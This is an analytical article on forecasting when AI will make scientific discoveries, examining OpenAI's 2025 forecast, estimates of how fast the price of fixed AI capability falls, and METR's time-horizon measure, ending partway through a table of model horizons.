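# Forecasting scientific discovery by AI from falling inference costs and rising capability

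## What is being forecast, and how a trend becomes a date

Companies and researchers have begun to predict when AI systems will make scientific discoveries. They often mention two trends alongside these dates: the price of a given level of AI performance falls steeply each year, and AI systems can complete increasingly long and difficult tasks. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published the best-known forecast of this kind on 6 November 2025.

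### OpenAI's forecast of November 2025

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) is a short company post, mostly about policy. The forecast fills three paragraphs near the top and contains four claims:

- Within a few years AI went from software tasks that take a person a few seconds to tasks that take a person more than an hour. OpenAI expected tasks of days or weeks "soon".
- The cost of a given level of intelligence has dropped, and "40x per year is a reasonable estimate over the last few years".
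- In 2026 AI will be capable of making "very small discoveries".
- In "2028 and beyond" OpenAI is "pretty confident" that it will have systems capable of "more significant discoveries".

OpenAI presents figures for past task length and cost alongside statements about 2026 and 2028, but never derives the dates from the figures. Readers can easily assume a link. The Decoder's news report *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane for you to notice* describes the falling cost as "a major factor" in the forecast, which goes further than what OpenAI wrote.

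OpenAI gives its reason for the forecast in a parenthesis, saying that it could be wrong, but "this is what our research progress appears to indicate". That makes the forecast closer to testimony from insiders than to an extrapolation. If the price decline slowed from 40x a year to 5x, nothing in OpenAI's stated reasoning would require a new date. Outsiders also cannot check the reasoning, because the research progress is OpenAI's own and the post contains no data on it.

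The forecast is also loosely worded. OpenAI doesn't define either size of discovery. "Capable of making" refers to an ability, which a system could have before anyone sees it discover anything. "2028 and beyond" has no closing date, so the forecast would still stand if 2028 ended without a significant discovery. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI counts systems that discover knowledge "either autonomously, or by making people more effective", so a system that is only a good research assistant would qualify.

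### How the forecast took shape

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been giving versions of the forecast all year. His February essay on the economics of AI, *Three Observations* (2025), gives a lower rate for the cost trend, with the cost of using a given level of AI falling about 10x every 12 months. Altman sets no date for discovery there, saying only that scientific progress will "likely be much faster than it is today". His example of the cost trend is the price per token of two OpenAI models, which dropped about 150x between early 2023 and mid-2024. That is roughly 28x a year, well above his general rate of 10x.

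In 2025 Sam Altman made three forecasts about AI and scientific discovery in 2026, two of them in talks. The most ambitious is in Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), the transcript of an event at the venture capital firm. He said that 2026 might already bring "some very large scientific discoveries", by AI or by people with its help, but added that this was a guess off the top of his head. He was more careful on 2 June 2025, at a conference of the data company Snowflake. BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025) reports that he would bet on agents helping to discover new knowledge the next year "in some limited cases, at least in some small ways". Later that month he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would likely see systems that can "figure out novel insights".

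In a livestream that OpenAI (2025) held on 28 October, Altman called it "plausible" that the models of 2026 would begin to make small discoveries, with "medium or maybe even larger discoveries" by 2028. He gave the 40x figure separately, when answering a question about how OpenAI can afford to offer so much for free. Nine days later, the company's post expressed more confidence in a smaller 2026 forecast, changing "plausible" to "expect" and "small" to "very small".

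On the livestream, OpenAI also announced an internal goal of a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a likelier source for the year 2028 than the price of tokens. A company that plans to have an automated researcher in a given year will expect larger discoveries from about that year on. Altman warned that "we have set goals and missed them miserably before".

Altman has since returned to the subject without being more precise. According to Rediff's *Sam Altman Predicts AI Will Fuel* (2026), he said at an Amazon conference in December 2026 that OpenAI's next class of models would help people "discover new science" and that progress would accelerate through 2027. The report doesn't say how large the discoveries would be or how to test for them.

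### Prices, benchmarks and time horizons

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and companies usually charge for inference by the million tokens.

Prices per token are hard to compare on their own because a token from a strong model is worth more than a token from a weak one. Researchers therefore choose a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, and find the lowest price at which any model reaches it. This is called the price at fixed capability. For example, GPQA is a widely used benchmark of doctoral-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 39% on it, so researchers can track what it costs each year to reach 39%.

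The research organisation Epoch AI did this kind of calculation for six benchmarks. It found that the price of matching GPT-4's performance on a set of doctoral-level science questions fell 40x a year. OpenAI gives the same number but names no source. For other benchmarks and scores, Epoch AI found annual falls from 9x to 900x.

Even at fixed capability, the price per token can mislead. If a new model costs a tenth as much per token but uses twenty times as many tokens to reach an answer, the answer costs twice as much. In a later post on the economics of its models, OpenAI says the right measure is the cost of a successful outcome, including retries, errors and human oversight. That is surely correct for research, but this cost is much harder to measure.

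The capability measure closest to OpenAI's claim about task length is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model takes. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, used the idea more loosely in the OpenAI livestream. He put the current models at "about five hours" and pointed to their results in contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics. The company's post nine days later gives "more than an hour" for software engineering. The two statements are compatible, but they are very different starting points for an extrapolation.

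### Two formulas

Both trends are usually described as exponential, meaning that the quantity changes by the same factor over equal periods. The annual factor is the factor by which a price changes in one year. A price that falls 10x a year ends the year at a tenth of where it began.

If the annual factor is F, then after t years the price has dropped to 1/F^t of its starting value. It has halved when F^t = 2. Solving for t and converting to days gives:

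halving time in days = 365 × ln 2 / ln(annual factor)

The logarithm has a surprising effect, which is that large differences between annual factors turn into modest differences between halving times.

| Annual factor | Halving time | What $1,000 of use costs two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | 157 days | $40 |
| 10x | 110 days | $10 |
| 13x | 99 days | $5.92 |
| 40x | 69 days | $0.63 |

Going from a 5x to a 40x annual fall in price cuts the halving time by a little more than half, but it cuts the bill after two years by a factor of 64. Whether two estimates of the price trend roughly agree therefore depends a good deal on whether one compares halving times or two-year bills.

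The conversion also helps with figures quoted over odd periods. Bret Taylor, the chairman of OpenAI's board, said in March 2026 that the cost of running a state-of-the-art model had fallen 100-fold in 18 months (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI Chairman Said AI Model Costs Fell 100-Fold in 18 Months*, 2026). That is about 22x a year, or a halving time of 82 days, which lies between Altman's 10x and OpenAI's 40x. Taylor also said that quality rose 50% over the same period, so he may not have been describing a fixed level of capability.

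For a quantity that grows, such as the time horizon, the question is how long it takes to reach a target:

time to target = doubling time × log2(target / present level)

The logarithm to base 2 counts the doublings still needed. Take Pachocki's five hours as the present level, and a working month of 160 hours as the target. The ratio is 32, so five doublings remain. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that takes 20 months from October 2025 and ends in June 2027. If it doubles every seven months, it takes 35 months and ends in September 2028. (Both doubling times are assumptions here, chosen to show the arithmetic.)

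If the starting point is one hour instead of five, the same target needs 7.3 doublings, and the dates move to March 2028 and January 2030. This gives four dates for one target, spread over more than two and a half years, even though every case assumes a perfectly exponential trend.

An error in the doubling time matters more than an error in the target, because it changes the whole wait in proportion. If the right target is twice as long as assumed, the date moves by only one doubling time. The formula still needs a target, though, and nobody has shown what task length, in hours, corresponds to a discovery.

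### What the argument has to assume

To get from the two trends to a discovery date, one needs four premises:

1. The price of a fixed level of capability keeps falling.
2. The capability of the best models keeps rising.
3. Discovery lies on the scale that people are measuring, so that a system far enough up the scale can make discoveries.
4. Nothing outside AI holds discovery back.

We can use the price trend at a fixed capability to forecast when something that AI already does will become affordable. Suppose a model can produce a certain kind of result for $100,000, and a university department would pay $1,000. If the price falls 40x a year, the department waits about 15 months, and at 5x it waits nearly three years. We can't use the trend to forecast a result that no model can produce at any price, because there is no price to extrapolate.

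Cheaper inference could still help to raise capability, because a fixed budget then buys more of it. Pachocki emphasized this in the livestream, saying that models improve when they spend longer working on a problem and that people should be content to use "entire data centers" for scientific breakthroughs. Altman's rule in *Three Observations* is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Taken literally, this means that if a fixed budget buys ten times as many resources each year as the year before, intelligence rises by the same amount each year while the price falls exponentially. This is a rule of thumb from an essay and should not carry much weight, but it does show that a 40x fall in price need not produce anything close to a 40x gain in ability.

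Altman came close to stating the premise about the scale at the Snowflake conference. In remarks quoted by Cloud Wars, he said that AI could already automate repetitive work over short time horizons, and that as the horizons lengthen and the level rises, "at some point you get an AI scientist". The forecast depends on when that point comes. Unlike a contest problem, a research question may have no answer that anyone already knows and no judge who can mark it. In his February essay, Altman distinguishes handling longer tasks from having original ideas. He imagines a software agent that can handle tasks up to a couple of days long but "will not have the biggest new ideas".

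Plenty of research consists of patiently applying a known method to a question nobody had got round to. For such work, the length of task a system can sustain seems a fair guide to whether it will succeed, so the premise is easier to believe for small discoveries than for large ones.

Altman wrote in June 2025 that intelligence and energy "have been the fundamental limiters on human progress". If he is right, abundant AI would remove one of the two main obstacles. The claim is most plausible in mathematics, where a proof needs no laboratory. It is much less plausible in medicine, where a promising molecule must still be tested in patients, and the length of a trial depends on the disease and on regulatory requirements.

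### What counts as a discovery

OpenAI gave no definitions, so anyone testing its forecast has to supply some. Here, "small discovery" means a new, checked result of interest to specialists, and "major discovery" means one that changes a field or its applications.

A mistaken claim from OpenAI shows why "new" and "checked" both belong there. In October 2025, senior people at the company, including Kevin Weil, who leads its science team, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to several unsolved mathematical problems. The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering* reports that mathematicians soon pointed out that the model had found existing solutions in old papers, and that Weil and his colleagues deleted their posts. Weil later argued, reasonably, that finding forgotten answers still speeds up science, but such answers are not discoveries, and counting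 them would make the forecast far too easy to confirm.

The definitions do not specify how much of the work the AI must do. A new, checked result can come from a mathematician who got one useful lemma from a model, or from a model that found and proved a theorem alone, so any tally has to record separately how much the AI did. The definitions also do not exactly match OpenAI's wording. A result too slight to interest any specialist does not count as a small discovery here, though OpenAI might well have called it a very small one.

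## How fast the price of a fixed level of capability falls

Since 2024, AI researchers and economists have repeatedly measured how fast the price of a fixed level of AI capability falls. Their estimates range from under 2x to 900x a year. Usage that costs $1,000 today would cost about $350 in two years if the price fell 1.7x a year, and about a tenth of a cent if it fell 900x a year.

Much of this gap comes from differences in what each researcher priced. Some tracked the price of the cheapest model that reaches a certain score, others added up the cost of running a whole benchmark, and one built a price index for the entire market, as economists do for computers. They also chose different years and levels of capability, which greatly affects the estimates.

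### The cheapest model above a score

The simplest way to measure the fall is to track the price of the cheapest model that scores above a set level on a benchmark. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, gives a formal version. If s(x) is the score a system gets when it spends x dollars, the price of a target score is the smallest x for which s(x) reaches the target.

In an early example, a 2024 post for the venture capital firm a16z, Appenzeller found that the price of a fairly low score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had fallen 1,000x in three years, or 10x a year. The price of a higher score, 83, which GPT-4 was the first model to reach, in March 2023, had fallen about 62x by the time of the post.

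Cottier and three colleagues at Epoch AI used the same method in their March 2025 study, which found that prices fell by 9x to 900x a year. For every score, they listed the models that set a new low price, then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those prices. The slope of the line gives the factor by which the price falls each year.

Six models lie behind the study's 40x for GPT-4's level, the figure that OpenAI's post also gives. The benchmark is GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, and prices are per million tokens:

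| Release date | Model | Score | Listed price | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| 26 February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| 10 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| 13 December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

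The listed price fell from $37.50 for GPT-4 to $0.12 for Phi 4 in 640 days, a factor of 313, or about 27x a year. Over the same period, the fitted line falls from $53.03 to $0.08, a factor of 663, or about 41x a year. The well-known figure of 40x a year is therefore the slope of the fitted line, which starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's.

The fall was also uneven. By May 2024 the listed price had dropped to $0.13, a rate of about 130x a year, but over the next seven months it fell by only one more cent. A forecaster extrapolating from these prices in May 2024 would have predicted a much faster decline than one doing so in December.

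GPT-4 scores 33% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data, lower than the 39% mentioned earlier. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gets about 25%. The 40x figure therefore describes how much the price fell for doing slightly better than chance on a hard science exam. That level of performance is of little use to scientists, so how fast it got cheaper is weak evidence about the price of research.

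The 900x figure appears to come from the price of matching GPT-4o's score of 53% on the same benchmark. That series includes only four models and covers seven months of 2024. The listed price fell 63x, from $7.50 to $0.12, and the fitted line extrapolates this to roughly 900x over a full year, a fall nobody observed. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest declines are also the most recent and may not persist. At the slow end, the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's level on MMLU fell about 9x a year, based on six models over nineteen months.

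PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's AI Index for a fall in the price of GPT-3.5-level performance from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 21x a year. Both prices also appear in Epoch AI's data, for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, so this popular figure probably isn't independent confirmation.

### The cost of running a whole benchmark

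Prices per token became especially misleading in late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which write many intermediate steps before they answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated the cost of running each model on the whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens the model used, as recorded by Epoch AI, by the lowest available price per token. The prices came from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks AI models and their prices, and cover April 2024 to October 2025.

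For each benchmark they fitted this equation:

log(cost of benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

The logit of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)). It stretches the scale near the top, so that going from 90% to 95% counts about as much as going from 50% to 68%. The coefficient β₂ measures how the cost changes over time when the score stays the same. With natural logarithms and time in years, the cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year, so a β₂ of −2.3 means a 10x annual fall.

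The largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. The smallest, for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix bugs in real software, has 21 prices for 19 models. Before fitting the equation, Gundlach and colleagues dropped every model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one, since a buyer who cares about cost would not choose it. They found that costs fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on GPQA Diamond and a set of competition math problems. When they kept all the models, the decline was smaller by almost a factor of two.

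The average price decline on SWE-bench Verified looks similar, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include no decline. This uncertainty is unfortunate because, of the tests used, repairing software is the closest to paid work.

They also sorted the GPQA Diamond models into bands by score. The cost of reaching the top band fell 31x a year, but only 1.7x for the bottom band. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates by Erol and colleagues that show a similar spread. By those estimates, the cost of solving problems fell 24.5x a year for MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, and 3.23x for AIME 2024, a harder competition.

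Gundlach and colleagues offer three reasons why their results are so much lower than the top of Epoch AI's range: they count the tokens, they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark, and their data begin in April 2024, after the early rush of price cuts. Epoch AI's series for GPT-4's level of capability supports the third reason, since nearly all of the price decline in that series had happened by May 2024.

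### The cost of an answer

*The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, September 2026), a larger study from Epoch AI, holds the score fixed and also counts the tokens used. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, equivalent to a 13-fold fall each year, or a halving every 99 days.

According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report, the study covers five benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, the first three tiers of the difficult mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, chess puzzles, and Mystery Game Puzzles. Costs fell 50% to 52% a quarter in mathematics (16x to 19x a year) and 39% to 43% a quarter in the games (7x to 9x a year). These ranges are much narrower than those in the 2025 study, probably in part because each series covers about three years.

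Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, illustrate the result with OpenAI's reasoning model o3. It could reach 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. GPT-5.6 Luna, a later OpenAI model, reached the same score in mid-2026 for $0.0004, about 725x less. (The 75% allows for guessing, and corresponds to 81.25% of answers correct.)

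This score is much higher than GPT-4's 33%, so it is more relevant to science. But the example is not typical of the trend, since a 725x fall in 18 months is about 80x a year, six times the average factor. Roodman and Bye also date o3 to 31 January 2025, when OpenAI released only the smaller o3-mini. Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* puts the o3 result in the spring of 2025, which fits the full model's release that April. Counting from April raises the rate for this example to nearly 200x a year.

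The most useful finding for forecasts is that the cost of a given score falls more slowly as time passes after a model first reaches it. In three of the five benchmarks, the cost falls fastest just after that point. Pplware reports that, averaged over all five, the cost falls 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later, equivalent to annual declines of about 75x and 4.7x.

This helps explain why Cottier's team found such high rates for scores that models had only just reached, and why the top band in Gundlach's data got cheaper so much faster than the bottom band. It may also explain why *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the cost of running evaluations on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, falls 73x a year. That is close to the rate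 for brand-new capabilities.

The slowdown has consequences for dates. Recall the university department that would pay $1,000 for a result that costs $100,000. If a model has only just become able to produce the result, and the rate slows evenly from 66% to 32% a quarter over two years, the department waits about 16 months. If models could already produce the result two years ago, so that the 32% rate applies from the start, it waits about three years. (The even slowing is an assumption.)

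Extrapolating the initial rate produces larger errors over longer periods. A forecaster who saw costs fall 66% in one quarter and expected that rate to continue would predict a 5,600x fall over two years. If the decline slows evenly, the fall is about 350x, one-sixteenth of the forecast.

### Comparison with earlier technologies

Emberson and Roodman set their 13x beside the price histories of four other technologies. Pplware gives the annual factors, from which the halving times follow:

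| Technology | Period | Annual factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | 2023 to 2026 | 13x | 99 days |
| DNA sequencing | 2001 to 2025 | 1.84x | 14 months |
| Computing | 1940 to 2001 | 1.51x | 20 months |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991 to 2024 | 1.16x | 4.7 years |
| Household electricity in the United States | 1892 to 1973 | 1.05x | 14 years |

Roodman and Bye write that AI is getting cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing did. They are comparing rates of compound decline, so the price of AI halves about four times as often. By the same measure, AI is getting cheaper six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than batteries and 54 times faster than electricity. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats the claim that no other transformative technology has matched this pace.

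I think the claim is probably right for averages, but the comparison favors AI in one respect, because it sets three years of AI prices against periods of 24 to 81 years for everything else. An average over decades includes slow years as well as fast ones. A fairer test would compare AI with the best three years of each older technology, and the gap would surely be smaller.

Roodman and Bye also write that the price of AI has fallen 13x a year "over the past five years", although the benchmark data begin in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* explains that Epoch AI filled in the earlier years by extrapolating the trend and drawing on outside research. The article adds that the computing series stops in 2001 and the electricity series in 1973, well before solar power became cheap.

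A further difficulty, which Emberson and Roodman acknowledge, is that a score on GPQA Diamond is a stand-in for a changing collection of services, and nobody buys the score itself. A kilowatt-hour, by contrast, had a market price and was much the same product in 1973 as in 1892.

### A price index for the whole market

To measure inflation in a market where many products improve at once, economists often use a matched-model index, which averages the month-to-month price changes of individual products. This works badly for AI because companies seldom cut the price of an existing model. They instead release a better one at a similar price, and the index doesn't capture that improvement because it includes only price changes for existing models.

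A hedonic index avoids the problem by using regression to hold quality constant. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built one from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, combined scores on 64 benchmarks into a single capability estimate for each of 782 models, and could match 500 of them to prices. The regression is:

log(price per token) = α + β × capability + δ(month) + error

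Here β measures how much more a stronger model costs than a weaker one in the same month. The month effects δ show how the price of a fixed level of capability changes over time. Because β also changes, Zhu re-estimated the equation over rolling 13-month windows and joined the results.

The November 2026 revision gives a much slower decline than any estimate above for the best models. From January 2025 to July 2026, the index fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), which is a factor of 1.7, or 0.51 in natural logarithms. At that rate, the price of constant capability halves about every sixteen months, compared with every 99 days in Emberson and Roodman's study. A matched-model index fell just 7% a year over the same period.

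The decline came in jumps when new models arrived. Half of it occurred in February 2025, when the new models included DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and September 2025, when they included GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. From January to July 2026 the index rose slightly on net, though the uncertainty interval includes a modest fall.

A single month can change Zhu's estimate substantially. The paper's first version ran to August 2026 and reported an annual fall of 0.73 in the natural logarithm of price, or about 52%. But Zhu had taken August's prices from live web pages and every earlier month's from archived ones, and the set of listings changed almost entirely when the source did. Among the 203 models priced in both July and August, the median price change was zero. So Zhu ended the main series in July. Starting that series one month later, in February 2025, would lower the annual fall to about 35%.

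### Why the average falls more slowly than the cheapest model

From January 2025 to July 2026 the average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.46 standard deviations, while their average list price rose slightly. A hedonic index converts this into a price decline by valuing the extra capability at the market rate. In Zhu's main estimate, a model one standard deviation better typically costs about 1.75x as much, so the improvement is worth a factor of about 2.3 over the year and a half. The index can't fall very fast if strong models cost only moderately more than weak ones.

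A buyer who is content with the old level of capability can save much more by replacing a former flagship model with a small new one that gets the same score. The threshold method measures this saving, while the average also includes expensive models that such a buyer would not choose.

This doesn't account for the whole gap, however. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a fixed level of capability. That price fell 1.6x a year for models above the January 2025 median and 2.3x a year for models above the 75th percentile, both far slower than 13x a year. Some of the remaining difference must come from the number of tokens per answer, which the price per token doesn't reflect, and some from the period, because Zhu's data leave out the steep falls of 2023 and 2024.

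All of Zhu's main indices weight models equally, which may also affect the measured fall. For 56 models with usage records from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, quality-adjusted prices fell by a factor of about 7 in 2025 with equal weights and about 21 when Zhu weighted the models by tokens used. The intervals are wide and the sample comes from one marketplace, but the result suggests that the main index understates the fall for the models people use most.

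Zhu compares the index with an earlier one from the OECD, in which André and colleagues (2025) found that quality-adjusted prices fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or roughly 2.4x a year. The OECD index covers other kinds of AI as well as text, so the agreement between the two may be partly luck.

Zhu estimated the price of completed tasks, rather than tokens, by multiplying each model's price per token by the number of tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests. Two versions of the calculation gave a rising price and a third gave a falling one, but the intervals for all three trends include zero. The data therefore don't establish that the price per completed task fell, and the revised paper withdraws the result reported in the paper's first version.

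Zhu says that this result can't contradict Emberson and Roodman's. Emberson and Roodman look for the cheapest way to reach a score across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu's data on tasks cover only 14 of the 87 models that were cheapest for some score between April 2025 and July 2026. All of Zhu's token counts come from one measurement by Artificial Analysis in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. If a model began using fewer tokens per answer during 2025, these data could not show it.

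GPT-5.6 Luna's result in mid-2026 is weak evidence that the cost of an answer was still falling while Zhu's per-token index was flat, because it covers only one model on one benchmark. The price decline may still have paused during 2026.

### What makes the price fall

Better chips are the easiest cause to measure. Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys in AI chips grew about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Hardware alone therefore explains a fall in price by a factor of about 1.5 a year. NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the company's P100 cost in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance.

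Better algorithms explain more of the fall in price. To isolate their effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it. The researchers divided the price trend for these models by the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remaining fall, about 3x a year, to algorithms.

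They cite measurements by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who report a 3.1x gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025 with hardware held constant. If that gain took two years, it comes to only about 1.8x a year, so the support is weaker than it looks.

Much of the algorithmic progress consists of getting the same performance out of smaller models. According to Epoch AI's price data, getting GPT-3's score on MMLU in 2021 required GPT-3 itself, which has 175 billion parameters and cost $60 per million tokens. By September 2024, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters beat that score for $0.08 per million tokens.

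Developers often make such models by distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce the output of a large one. Clubic names distillation and quantisation, which means storing a model's parameters less precisely to save memory, as causes of the decline. Gundlach and colleagues mention distillation and mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the model for each token, as possible reasons why prices fall fastest at high levels of capability.

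Distillation requires a developer to have a large model that can do something before training a small one to copy it. The cheaper model often follows quite soon. Epoch AI finds that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. If a frontier model began to make discoveries of some kind, distillation might let many more people afford similar work a year later, but the lower price would not make the first discovery happen sooner.

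Multiplying 1.5x for chips by 3x for algorithms gives 4.5x a year. This nearly covers the lower end of Gundlach's 5x to 10x, but it leaves a factor of almost three between it and the 13x of Emberson and Roodman. (The estimates come from different periods and benchmarks, so the sum is rough.)

Competition is the most likely explanation for some of the rest. Gundlach and colleagues saw a sudden price drop among models scoring 40% to 60% on GPQA Diamond, but not among the open-weight models in that range. That looks more like companies giving up profit than like a technical advance. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze prices within six weeks in 2026. Emberson and Roodman suggest a similar explanation for the fast early declines, though they did not test it: the company that first reaches a new level of capability can charge extra until rivals catch up. Hindustan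 Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* describes this as a scarcity premium.

The cause of the price decline matters for forecasts. Chips and algorithms can keep improving for years, but a company can give up a high profit margin only once. If competition produced a large part of the decline since 2023, we should expect the price of any particular capability to fall more slowly once that margin is gone, which is the pattern Emberson and Roodman found.

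### Faults in the measurements

Most of these researchers worry about contamination, which occurs when benchmark questions end up in a model's training data. Developers may also deliberately train for a popular benchmark. In either case, a small, cheap model can match an older model's score without matching its ability, which makes the price of that ability seem to fall faster than it does. Appenzeller raised this concern about MMLU in 2024, and Emberson and Roodman raise it about their own five benchmarks.

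Zhu tested how much contamination could matter. Ten older benchmarks tie the capability scale together, and six of the nine that Zhu could examine showed signs consistent with contamination. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the distances between them, which a hedonic index depends on. Under Zhu's main method, the estimated annual price decline shrank from 40% to 29%, although the difference is within the margin of error. Under two other methods, it shrank from 53% to about 30% and from 59% to about 32%.

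The problem is worse for research than for most uses, because training on the answers can help a model pass a test without helping it with questions that nobody has answered. The cost of useful research help could therefore fall more slowly than the cost of a benchmark score, but none of these studies measures the cost of research help directly.

Zhu used list prices, but large customers often pay less through private agreements, bulk processing or discounts for repeated text. Actual prices therefore fell faster than the index if those discounts grew, and more slowly if they shrank. The threshold method has a different bias, because it assumes that buyers switch to the cheapest model as soon as it appears, which few do.

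These rates also do not measure total spending. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running benchmarks on each period's models stayed flat or rose, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. A laboratory that always uses the best model may therefore save nothing.

For a result a model has only just become able to produce, a 13x fall in price per year seems a reasonable central guess, with a faster fall in the first months. For older capabilities, 2x to 5x per year is a safer estimate. OpenAI's 40x figure was measured at a low score on one benchmark during an unusually fast period, so I would not use it to forecast dates after 2026.

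### The estimates side by side

Rates that the researchers gave as percentages or logarithms appear here as annual factors.

| Study | What it prices | Period | Method | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a16z | A million tokens | Three years to 2024 | Cheapest model above an MMLU score | About 10x |
| Epoch AI, study of 2025 | A million tokens | 2021 to early 2025; shorter for most scores | Line fitted to the cheapest models above a score | 9x to 900x; 40x at GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond |
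| Gundlach and colleagues | A complete run of a benchmark | April 2024 to October 2025 | Regression on cost, score and time | 5x to 10x; 1.7x to 31x by score band |
| Emberson and Roodman | Reaching a score, with all tokens counted | 2023 to 2026 | Cheapest route to a score | 13x; about 75x when new, 4.7x after two years |
| André and colleagues, OECD | AI models of several kinds | March 2023 to January 2025 | Quality-adjusted index | About 2.4x |
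| Zhu, main index | A million tokens | January 2025 to July 2026 | Hedonic index | 1.7x; 1.4x to 2.4x across methods |
| Zhu, cheapest models | A million tokens | January 2025 to July 2026 | Lowest price above a fixed capability | 1.6x to 2.3x |
| Zhu, completed tasks | A fixed set of tests | April 2025 to July 2026 | Hedonic index | No established decline |

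## How fast capability rises, and what dates the trends give

Forecasters can't use prices alone to date a discovery that no model can make yet, so they also need to know how quickly the best models are improving. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. By November 2026 the leading models had a 50% horizon of about one working week, and it was doubling roughly every four months.

### How METR measures a time horizon

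*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) started with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out a certain kind of file from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the longest, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

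To find these lengths, METR timed skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For the 21 tasks without human times, METR's researchers estimated the length.

Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which in a slightly rearranged form is:

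probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h.

A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks that are all about as long as its 50% horizon. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, when its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

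The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. Its slope gives the doubling time, which was 207 days for models from 2019 to early 2025 (95% interval 166 to 240 days). Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in the horizon of any single model, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon at once.

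### From two seconds to a working week

METR (2026) revised its tests in January, increasing the tasks from 170 to 228, and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. In the table below, GPT-2's value comes from the original paper and the next four from the January release. The last three are later, corrected values, as given in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a third-party page that draws on METR's data file.

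| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
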